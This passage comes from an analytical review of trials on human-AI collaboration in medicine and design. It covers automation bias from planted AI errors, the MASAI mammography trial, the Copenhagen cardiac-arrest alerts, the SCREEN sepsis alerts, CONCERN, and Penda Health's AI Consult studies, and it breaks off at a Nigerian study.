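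### Trials that plant wrong advice

Good models make few mistakes in any one set of cases, so a trial that uses their unaltered advice reveals little about automation bias. Some researchers therefore insert errors on purpose. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to judge AI output critically. One group could consult ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations, while the other could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Viewing the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

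The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the other group 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. Both groups received sound advice on half the cases, so the loss on the other half was probably larger than these average differences. The course evidently did not fully protect physicians from flawed advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so we can't estimate how much the course helped.

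The trial also had no group working without AI, so it shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but not whether it is worse than no advice. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) made that comparison with 259 US clinicians deciding on treatment for acute respiratory failure. When they saw inaccurate predictions, they were significantly less accurate than when they worked alone, and they both overtreated and undertreated more patients. Hiding the inaccurate predictions reduced the damage. But clinicians then became more likely to leave patients who needed treatment untreated, perhaps because they found the absence of a prediction reassuring.

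Physicians may also agree with a wrong tool without being influenced by it, because a case that the software gets wrong may be hard for them too. To measure this, Cusacovich and colleagues ran their assistant in the background of the unassisted consultations. When its main suggestion was wrong, physicians who could not see it made the same wrong diagnosis 38.8% of the time, compared with 55.8% for those who could. Only the 17-point difference could be due to the assistant, and it could also be due to chance. Counting every shared error as automation bias would have more than tripled the estimate.

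Experience partly protects people from following wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced radiologists. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, likewise found that medical students and the least experienced physicians were the most likely to follow wrong advice.

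Being sceptical of AI seems to protect less against its errors. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most physicians gave those patients more of the drug and judged it more effective for them, whether or not they thought the AI was reliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

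People who cannot tell good advice from bad will follow some bad advice and reject some good advice, so these findings can be consistent with the radiologist experiment, in which people gave the AI too little weight. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners looking for disease in the gullet also disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Telling people who cannot judge the advice to trust the tool more, or less, only reduces one error by increasing the other.

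Physicians need a signal of which advice to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested such a signal on 72 physicians who had AI training. They again received wrong advice in three of six cases, this time from ChatGPT-5.1. Half of them also saw the model's average accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on accuracy ratings from three different language models. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the other (interval 1.4 to 13.9). The errors were deliberate, though, and may have been unusually easy for other models to catch. If several models make the same mistake, the light could be green for a wrong answer.

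### Design teams

The pooled results were more favourable for creation tasks, and design is mostly a creation task, but the best-known experiment with engineering teams is discouraging. In *A cautionary tale about the impact of AI on human design teams*, Zhang, Raina and colleagues (2021) gave remote teams a design problem that changed abruptly partway through. Help from a deep-learning AI improved the work of weak teams before the change, but it made strong teams perform worse both before and after it.

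Carnegie Mellon University's *Human & AI Hybrid Teams*, a summary of such experiments with truss bridges (frameworks of straight bars), attributes the harm to mental overload and to confidence that the results did not justify. This seems to conflict with the meta-analysis, in which pairs did best when people were the stronger party. The difference may come from the time it takes to consider advice. Someone classifying a bird can dismiss a bad suggestion in a second, but a design team has to study a proposed structure before rejecting it, which leaves less time for its own ideas. A strong team loses this time too, and has less to gain from the advice.

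AI may do better at managing an engineering team than at proposing designs. In another experiment described by Carnegie Mellon University, an AI manager chose in real time from a list of possible interventions. Its teams did about as well as those with a human manager, and a little better when they had to adapt. The human managers had to use the same list and complained that it restricted them, so the comparison may understate what a good human manager can do.

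Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran a much larger test at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, they randomly assigned 791 of its professionals to develop product ideas alone or with a colleague, and with or without generative AI. Each pair had one person from the commercial side and one from research and development, and the problems were real ones from the business. At least two expert judges rated each solution. The researchers' article *Having an AI on your team can increase performance* reports that, compared with individuals without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher and individuals with AI scored 0.37 higher. If scores follow a bell curve, the second gain would move a typical individual's solution from the middle of the ranking to about the 64th percentile.

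One person with AI thus did about as well as two people without it. The AI also helped people think beyond their own department, which is much of the reason for forming such pairs. The experiment shows that AI improved what people produced, but it had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it gives no evidence on how much the people added to the AI. Because the judges rated proposals, the experiment also doesn't show whether the products would have worked, sold or been safe.

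A persuasive proposal can also be wrong. In an experiment with management consultants, summarised by Harvard Business School, those using GPT-4 on a product innovation task completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. On a second task, a question of brand strategy, the researchers had hidden the crucial fact in interview notes, and the AI missed it. Consultants answered correctly 84.5% of the time without AI, 70.6% with AI, and 60% with AI plus an introduction to writing prompts. The second task is more relevant to safety work, because one overlooked detail in a hazard analysis (the systematic search for ways a system could injure someone) can matter more than the overall quality of the document. None of these experiments asked designers to carry out such an analysis.

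### The disowned materials paper

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a late-2024 paper by a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), seemed to provide evidence from real industrial design work. It described a large US company that had supposedly given 1,018 scientists a tool for proposing new materials, introducing it to teams in random order. Scientists with the tool reportedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and product innovation reportedly rose by 17%. The paper had not yet passed peer review, but the press and other researchers cited it widely, and the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor praised it.

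In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials science asked the two economists how the tool worked and how the company had achieved such gains. They could not resolve his doubts and took the matter to MIT, which began a confidential review. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the source, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the findings. It asked that the paper be removed from the public server hosting it and from consideration at the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. By then the author had left the university. MIT cited student privacy and did not publish its review, so outsiders do not know exactly what it found.

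No estimate of what AI contributes to design should use the paper's figures. Losing the study matters because it appeared to have what the other design experiments lack: random assignment, a long period of real work, and results measured in materials and patents. Most of the remaining evidence comes from tasks that last hours or days and end with a rating.

### What written cases and short tasks leave out

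A written case tests only part of a physician's work, because someone has already questioned the patient, chosen which facts to mention and left out most of the irrelevant ones. A language model that performs well on written cases may do worse when the physician forgets to ask about a recent journey or the patient plays down a symptom. This matters most when comparing the model with a physician, because the physician gets no credit for being able to look at the patient and ask another question. Cusacovich and colleagues restored some of this interaction by simulating consultations, but their patients were also language models, following instructions about what to reveal.

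The error rate in planted-error trials is also artificial. Suppose very experienced radiologists behave as they did in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, with 82.3% of ratings correct after right suggestions and 45.5% after wrong ones. If 30% of suggestions are wrong, as in that experiment, 71% of their ratings will be correct. If only 5% are wrong, 80% will be. For inexperienced radiologists, the same calculation gives 62% and 77%. Planted-error trials can therefore measure how people respond to a mistake, but estimating the damage in practice also requires the tool's real error rate. Even then, the calculation may be too optimistic, since people who rarely meet an error may stop looking for one.

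A session of an hour or two is also too short to show whether people learn the tool's weak points or lose their own skills. Vaccaro and colleagues note that their pooled estimates leave both questions open, along with how working with AI affects an organisation's performance.

Finally, an experiment usually ends when the participant submits an answer. A physician who misses a diagnosis in a written case loses marks, but in a clinic the mistake can still be corrected if a laboratory result arrives the next morning, a nurse raises a concern or the patient comes back. A tool that prevents errors the clinic would have caught anyway will therefore look better in an experiment than in a trial that follows patients. A tool that introduces errors nobody is looking for may also look better than it should, because the harm appears only after the experiment is over.

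## Randomised trials of detection and warning tools in medicine

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram every 18 months to two years, and two breast radiologists normally read each one. The second reading catches some cancers that the first misses, but it doubles the work, and breast radiologists are in short supply. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether an AI system could select the examinations that need a second reader. The trial ran inside the national screening programme and followed women for two years, so researchers could count cancers found after radiologists had cleared a woman.

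### How MASAI divides the reading

In the trial reported by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the hospital's image archive randomly assigned each examination to one of two groups after a radiographer had taken the images. The radiologists knew which group it was in, but the woman and the radiographer did not. In the comparison group, two radiologists read the images without AI. The second could see the first's verdict, as is usual in that region, so the two readings were not independent.

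In the other group, a commercial product called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

The radiologist could see the score of every examination. For scores of 8 to 10, the software could also mark suspicious spots on the image, but the radiologist first read the image without the marks. The researchers left marks off lower-scoring examinations to avoid distracting the radiologist and causing false alarms.

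Only radiologists could decide to recall a woman for further tests. In both groups, they could take a difficult case to a meeting where two of them decided together. The software also flagged roughly the 1% of examinations with the highest risk, and the radiologists had instructions to recall all of these women unless the finding was an obvious false positive.

The radiologists used that exception freely, recalling only 189 (39%) of the first 490 women with this flag. Of those 189, 136 had cancer, and they accounted for more than half of all the cancers that screening found in the AI group. The 2023 analysis came too early to show how many of the other 301 women later developed cancer, so we can't judge from it whether the radiologists were right not to recall them.

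The same analysis shows how unevenly the score spread the cancers:

| Score | Readers | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,100 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Radiologists in the AI group made 46,345 readings, including those at joint meetings, 44% fewer than the 83,231 in the other group. The researchers did not time the work, but at 50 readings an hour the difference comes to about 740 hours.

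MASAI did not test letting the software alone clear everyone with a score of 1 to 7, which would spare radiologists three quarters of the examinations. The table counts only cancers that a radiologist found, so it can't show how many were missed at each score.

### Finding more cancers

The 2023 analysis was a safety check on the first 80,000 women. The researchers could have stopped the trial if the detection rate in the AI group had fallen to 3 per 1,000. The detection rate was 6.1 per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.1 per 1,000 in the comparison group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

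A second analysis covered all of the nearly 106,000 women. Radiologists found cancer in 338 women in the AI group and 262 in the other group, an increase of 29%, according to Lund University's *AI-supported breast cancer screening*. Only seven more women in the AI group had a false alarm. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, gives the confidence interval for the increase in detection as 9% to 51%.

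This was good evidence that radiologists in the AI group found more cancer, but finding more is not always a benefit. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never make the woman ill, and treating them only does harm. The risk of such needless treatment is greatest with in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. These made up 23 of the 76 extra cancers.

For this reason, the trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. If the extra detection caught dangerous cancers early, there should be fewer interval cancers.

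### Non-inferior but not shown to be superior

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the trial, which randomised 105,934 women. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, 12% fewer than the 1.76 per 1,000 in the comparison group. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the comparison group.

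MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, meaning that it tested whether the new method was worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. This design makes sense when the new method has another advantage, such as saving nearly half the readings. *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), the trial's registry entry, gives the margin as 20%, so to succeed the trial had to rule out an interval-cancer rate more than 1.2 times that of double reading.

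The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported screening was non-inferior because the top of that interval is below the margin of 1.2. It was not shown to be superior because the interval includes 1. The data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, and a difference of 11 cancers between two groups of about 53,000 women could easily be due to chance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, calls the 12% reduction nonsignificant.

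Choosing the margin means judging how much added risk to accept in return for less work. These data do not show that the method is safe enough for someone who would accept at most 10% more interval cancers.

Sensitivity did differ significantly. It was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the comparison group, while specificity was 98.5% in both. But the gain in sensitivity is largely the earlier rise in detection in another form. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

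AI group: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

Comparison group: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%, so more than two thirds of the improvement would have appeared without any fall in interval cancers.

If all 76 extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers, but it had 11 fewer. Chance may account for part of the gap. Some of the 76 would probably have been found at the next screening, in which case these women were diagnosed a year or two earlier, and some might never have caused illness. Lång and colleagues point to later screening rounds as a test, because the detection rate should fall back after the first round if AI brings diagnoses forward.

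The interval cancers in the AI group also looked less dangerous. Fewer were invasive (75 against 89 in the control group), larger than 2 cm (38 against 48) or of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). These results are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues present the comparisons as descriptive, so they don't establish a difference.

MASAI has no results on deaths from breast cancer. All the readings were done at one Swedish centre, with one make of mammography machine and one AI product. Most of the radiologists were experienced, and only those with more than two years of practice could read alone. The reduction in readings also depends on having a second reader to remove. In Korea's national programme one radiologist reads each mammogram, so any benefit there has to come from better detection. A non-randomised study did report better detection. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence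 in Screening Mammography* advises against averaging such studies with MASAI because they were designed to answer different questions.

According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, randomised trials give the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, the inspection of the bowel with a camera. In both, the software marks something in an image that the doctor can then examine. The evidence for warnings about a patient's condition is more mixed.

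### Cardiac arrest in emergency calls

When someone's heart stops, the caller can keep blood flowing by pressing on the patient's chest, but often only if the dispatcher recognises the cardiac arrest and explains what to do. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested software that listened to emergency calls in Copenhagen and updated its estimate of the chance of cardiac arrest every second. When the estimate passed a set threshold, the software could show a conspicuous alert on the dispatcher's screen. Dispatchers could ignore the alert, but if they accepted it, they had to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician at once.

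Across 169,049 calls, which included 1,110 cardiac arrests, the software detected 85.0% of the arrests and dispatchers 77.5%, and the software was about 20 seconds faster. When the software suspected an arrest, the researchers randomly showed or suppressed its alert. In the 654 confirmed arrests they analysed, dispatchers recognised 93.1% with the alert and 90.5% without it (P = 0.15). Dispatchers were no faster with the alert, and they began instructions for chest compressions about as often with it (64.8%) as without it (61.9%).

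The trial had little chance of finding the effect the researchers expected. They chose its size to detect a difference of ten percentage points, based on the earlier gap between the software and the dispatchers. But the trial included only arrests that the software had detected, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of those without help. If they had obeyed every alert, the gain would still have been only 9.5 points. A rough confidence interval calculated from the counts runs from −2 to 7 points, so the alert may have helped a little, or not at all.

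Dispatchers who saw the alert still missed 22 cardiac arrests that the tool had correctly identified. One likely reason is that about four in five alerts were false. Another may be that the tool gave no reason for an alert, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out. A dispatcher in the middle of a call can't easily check an unexplained warning, so they have to either trust it or carry on with their own questions.

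Blomberg and colleagues estimate that obeying every alert in both groups would have identified 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with a full emergency response. That is about 28 ambulances for each extra arrest, but only a 2.7% increase in such dispatches. Whether this would be worthwhile depends on how busy the ambulances are and how many of the 54 patients would have lived, which the trial did not measure.

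The same dispatchers handled calls in both groups, so contamination between the groups may have hidden part of the benefit. The researchers also say they should have trained the dispatchers more. They compare their result with an earlier trial of software for interpreting a baby's heart rate during labour, which also found no evidence of fewer poor outcomes.

### Sepsis alerts on hospital wards

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that can be hard to recognise early. The SCREEN trial, by Yaseen Arabi and colleagues, tested an electronic alert for it in five Saudi hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021. The alert used a simple rule, with no machine learning, and appeared if a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure or an altered mental state. The nurse then had to notify the medical team, and the physician had to record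 whether the patient's condition looked like sepsis.

In this stepped-wedge trial, the alerts ran hidden on each ward until it was that ward's turn to display them. An appraisal by Critical Care Reviews gives results for 60,055 admissions. Within 90 days, 3.2% of patients on wards with visible alerts died in hospital, compared with 3.1% on wards where the alerts were hidden. After statistical adjustment, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts (interval 7% to 23% lower).

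The fall in deaths reported in HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) therefore depends on the adjustment. There was good reason to adjust, because more of the intervention patients in a stepped-wedge trial come late in the study, which here meant during the pandemic. Of the patients on wards with visible alerts, 11.8% had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of the others, and more of them had weakened immune systems. If they were sicker but no more likely to die, the alerts may have saved lives. But a model that overcorrects for the pandemic would show a benefit that did not exist.

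Care changed in the intended direction when staff could see the alerts, though not by much. After an alert, staff tested the blood for lactate, a sign of poor circulation, within 12 hours in 14.2% of patients with a visible alert and 10.3% of those with a hidden one. They gave intravenous fluids within 12 hours to 14.4% of the visible-alert group and 6.8% of the hidden-alert group, and new antibiotics at some point during the ward stay to 80.8% and 72.2%.

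A 15% reduction would mean about 165 fewer deaths than expected on the wards with visible alerts. If the alerts could help only the 4,299 patients who triggered them, they would have saved one in 26 of these patients. Yet compared with the rates for hidden alerts, only about 330 more of these patients received early fluids and about 370 more received antibiotics. Saving one life for about every two patients whose treatment changed would be a remarkably large effect. This calculation is crude, because the treatment figures are unadjusted and an alert can also lead to closer observation or faster treatment, but it suggests that the true benefit, if there is one, is smaller than 15%.

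Some results also suggested harm. After adjustment, patients on wards with visible alerts had 24% higher odds of an emergency call for cardiac or respiratory arrest, 20% higher odds of starting dialysis and 30% higher odds of infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that often takes hold after antibiotics. But fewer needed drugs to raise their blood pressure, and fewer acquired bacteria resistant to several antibiotics. The last result does not fit the simple explanation that the alerts led doctors to overuse antibiotics.

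### Warnings built from nurses' concern

The strongest recent result comes from a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. It tested CONCERN, an early warning system for patients whose condition is getting worse. Nurses who are worried about a patient check on that patient more often and write more notes, sometimes before the vital signs change much. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that CONCERN turns these patterns into an hourly risk score for the whole care team. The team sees the score as green, yellow or red, according to a summary by Peter Liu.

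The trial randomised 74 hospital units in two US health systems and covered about 60,000 admissions. NEJM Journal Watch reports that in-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with the system and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. The researchers report a 35.6% lower risk of death. This is smaller than the 42% reduction calculated from the two percentages because it compares the risk at any given moment of a hospital stay. It is the better measure here because patients in units with the system had shorter stays, and so less time in which to die in hospital. Neither figure includes deaths after discharge.

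Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* also reports that the risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care was 24.9% higher with the system. These transfers may be how the system saved lives, if staff moved patients in time who would otherwise have deteriorated on the ward. A hospital that counted such transfers as failures would have concluded that the system was making care worse.

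### What each tool asked people to do

False alarms alone probably don't explain the dispatchers' result, because a larger share of the mammography software's warnings were false. Only about one in 14 examinations with a score of 10 led to a cancer diagnosis, whereas nearly one in five emergency-call alerts was right. A tool with many false alarms is easier to work with if users can check a warning before acting on it. A radiologist who sees a high score or a mark looks at the image again, which takes a minute or so, and can still decide that nothing is wrong. A dispatcher had to commit an ambulance and a physician on the strength of the alert, while talking to a frightened caller.

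The radiologists also had more room to improve than the dispatchers. Standard double reading found 74% of the cancers that came to light by the end of follow-up. Dispatchers without the alert recognised 90.5% of the cardiac arrests in their trial, so there were few left for the software to detect.

In MASAI, the score determined how many radiologists read an examination, so most of the cut in readings would have happened even if they had ignored every score and mark. The rise in detection, however, depended on how they used the scores and marks. In the other three trials, a warning could help only if someone acted differently because of it.

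CONCERN may have succeeded because its warnings contained information that some of the team lacked. A physician who visits a ward twice a day does not know how often the nurse has looked in on a patient. The emergency-call software analysed the same conversation that the dispatcher heard. New information can't be the whole explanation if SCREEN's reduction in deaths is real, because its alert used only measurements already in the patient's record. But SCREEN required staff to respond, and managers received regular reports on how many alerts staff had dealt with. Nurses and physicians each acknowledged the alerts for more than 70% of the patients who triggered them, so the alert may have worked by making those measurements harder to overlook.

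These explanations remain conjecture, since the trials also differed in the illness, the setting and the outcome they measured. To find out how much the person's task matters, researchers would have to vary only that task and keep the tool the same. In MASAI, the AI score determined the number of readers and was also shown to them, so the two effects can't be separated. Lång and colleagues showed the score deliberately, expecting that radiologists who knew the risk would look harder at high-scoring images and raise fewer false alarms on low-scoring ones. In a randomised trial in Norway, the AI score also sorts the examinations, but according to the trial record on Syfrah, radiologists do not see the AI result at the first reading, only at the joint meeting about difficult cases.

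## Trials of language-model advice in clinics

Each warning in those trials concerned one danger, so researchers could count cancers or cardiac arrests. The effect of a language model's advice is harder to measure because the model can advise on almost any complaint. Researchers have studied AI Consult, a language-model tool, three times at Penda Health's Kenyan clinics, and each study came closer than the last to measuring patients' health.

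### The first version of AI Consult

Most Penda patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to consult. In the first version of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, the officer had to press a button to send the notes to the language model GPT-4o, which replied with written feedback. Officers used it in 47% of consultations between July and September 2024.

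In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had Kenyan physicians review 1,469 of these consultations. Of the model's replies, 99% agreed with local guidelines and about 3% contained invented or inaccurate content. In one case the model read "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". Although the advice was mostly sound, clinicians changed nothing in response to it in 62% of consultations.

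In 118 consultations, the advice led clinicians to remove or reduce a risk in their original plan. In another 362, they kept to a risky plan despite helpful advice. The physicians judged 115 replies potentially harmful, and clinicians adopted some or all of the harmful part in 67 of these cases. The researchers put uptake at 22% for beneficial advice and 58% for harmful advice, although the counts of 118 and 362 would put uptake of beneficial advice nearer 25%.

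The gap may reflect a reluctance to change plans more than a preference for bad advice, although taken literally it means these clinicians would have done better choosing at random. When the researchers re-examined the 37 replies that reviewers had classed as major safety concerns, they found that most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the notes. A clinician follows that kind of advice by doing nothing, whereas following good advice usually means changing the plan. Clinicians also reported losing confidence in the tool when its replies did not fit local conditions, such as when it suggested tests the clinic did not offer.

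### Advice that appears unasked

Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025 so that clinicians no longer had to ask for advice. The second version sends the notes to GPT-4o at five points: after the main complaint, the history and examination, the tests, the diagnosis and the medicines. The instructions to the model summarise Kenyan guidelines, describe Penda's clinics and give examples of notes that should get a green, yellow or red response. Only a red response, which signals a serious concern, interrupts the clinician.

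Much of the development work went into the timing and thresholds of the alerts. Penda first considered checking the notes only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Early versions showed red for gaps in the patient's history. Penda relaxed that rule because the alerts were too frequent, though missing vital signs still triggered red.

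Korom and colleagues tested this version on nearly 40,000 visits in early 2025. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits on a five-point scale. The two lowest scores counted as errors. Besides the 13% fall in treatment errors, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (interval 7% to 24%), 10% fewer errors in choosing tests and 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history.

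Ratings of history-taking are also the ones that fuller notes could most easily raise without any improvement in care. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Longer notes probably don't explain all of the improvement in ratings, because the physicians also found fewer wrong medicines and wrong main diagnoses with the tool. However, when two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only fair (0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

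The researchers also had language models grade the records. GPT-4.1 found 21.5% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool, while the physicians found 12.7% fewer. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians who get feedback from one language model may learn to write notes that another rates highly. The share of visits in which the first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 45–50% among the rest. The clinicians with the tool may have become better at medicine, at writing notes or at both, which makes this encouraging result harder to interpret.

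### A trial that followed patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that began in 16 Penda clinics four days after that study ended. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death.

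Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted as failures. Neither the callers nor the panel knew which group a patient belonged to. The trial lost only 90 patients to follow-up, whereas follow-up calls in the earlier study reached fewer than 40% of patients.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it, so the raw odds of failure were slightly higher with the tool (odds ratio about 1.08). After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, the estimated odds were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, interval 0.55 to 1.08).

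This can happen if the groups attend different clinics and failure is more common in some clinics than in others. In the invented example below, the tool cuts failures by a fifth in both clinics, but most patients in the tool group attend the clinic where failure is more common.

| | Clinic A | Clinic B | Both clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |
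| With the tool | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) | 104 of 4,000 (2.6%) |

The real groups were also unevenly distributed across clinics. The Kawangware clinic contributed 329 patients with the tool and 24 without it, while the Pipeline clinic contributed 90 and 585. The adjusted analysis largely compares patients within the same clinic, and the estimate favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics.

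The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but it is still weak evidence. There were 196 failures, about 12 per clinic on average, so a single clinic's result means little and the overall estimate depends heavily on the statistical model. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The 23% is the estimated reduction in the odds of failure after adjusting for the uneven groups; the number of failures did not decrease. In absolute terms, the adjusted estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to one more.

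### Too few failures to count

The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. That was a large effect to expect, because the advice changes only some plans and most patients recover anyway. With about 100 failures in each group, chance alone can make the two counts differ by 25 or more. Detecting the smaller reduction implied by the adjusted estimate, from 2% to about 1.55%, would take around 50,000 patients on roughly the same assumptions.

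The imprecision came more from the size of effect Agweyu and colleagues chose than from a low failure rate. They partly attribute it to a lower failure rate than they expected, but failure in the comparison group was 2.0%, as they had planned for. For rarer events such as hospital admission and death, they estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

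*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes the resulting choice researchers face between measures that clearly depend on the model's advice and outcomes such as death, which have many other causes. Patients' behaviour is not always a good substitute. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Some patients may have gone elsewhere for a medicine that the clinician had rightly refused.

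The trial linked no serious event to the tool. Admissions and deaths were similar in the two groups (14 with the tool, 17 without), but there were too few to rule out rare harm.

### Better notes, similar treatment

The panel also reviewed the records of 2,000 consultations. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for the diagnosis, the completeness of the notes and the treatment plan. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports this kind of result in its headline.

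The improvement in the notes is unsurprising, because the tool comments directly on what clinicians write and they could copy its suggestions into the record. Flaws in notes are also common enough for 2,000 records to show a difference.

But the researchers found little difference in specific treatments and diagnoses. Among patients with a fever, 76% received antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it. With the tool, clinicians diagnosed new high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults checked for it, compared with 5.5% without it. They also found malnutrition in young children at similar rates in both groups. Some of these comparisons involve only a few hundred patients, so they could easily miss a modest change.

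Several features of the trial may have hidden a benefit. Penda already audited its clinicians' work, which left less room for improvement, and two weeks is too short to see the benefit of treating high blood pressure. Officers in the two groups worked in the same buildings and could discuss cases. Because the trial followed soon after the 2025 study, some officers in the comparison group had probably used the tool before. If they had learned from it to avoid common mistakes, their patients would have benefited too.

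The trial also added no incentives to act on the advice, whereas in the 2025 study the fall in treatment errors became clear only after Penda had begun coaching clinicians. The trial may therefore be better evidence of the effect of installing the software than of what it can achieve with sustained management.

### Red alerts that clinicians only partly followed

The panel also examined 1,000 of the tool's red alerts from the trial. It rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered their response justified in only 284 cases. Clinicians had followed the advice fully in at most 195 of the other 716, so they rejected at least part of it without good reason in at least 521 cases.

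Partial acceptance can still do some good. A clinician who drops an unnecessary antibiotic but doesn't order the suggested test has removed one problem. Some of the refusals may also have been more justified than they appeared to the physicians who reviewed the alerts, because those physicians had not met the patients. A clinician may have known, but not recorded, that a patient could not afford a test or had already tried the recommended drug.

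### Physicians who examined the same patients

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a study in Kano, Nigeria, addressed that weakness by having a second clinician examine every patient. Between January and May 2025, 21 community health workers saw 660 patients at two private clinics. Like Penda's clinical officers, these workers had a three-year diploma, but their training focused on prevention, basic care and referral.

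The health worker questioned and examined the patient, then wrote a plan. A language model commented on the plan, and the worker revised it. A physician saw the patient afresh, made an independent plan and provided the treatment, so neither version of the worker's plan affected the patient's care.

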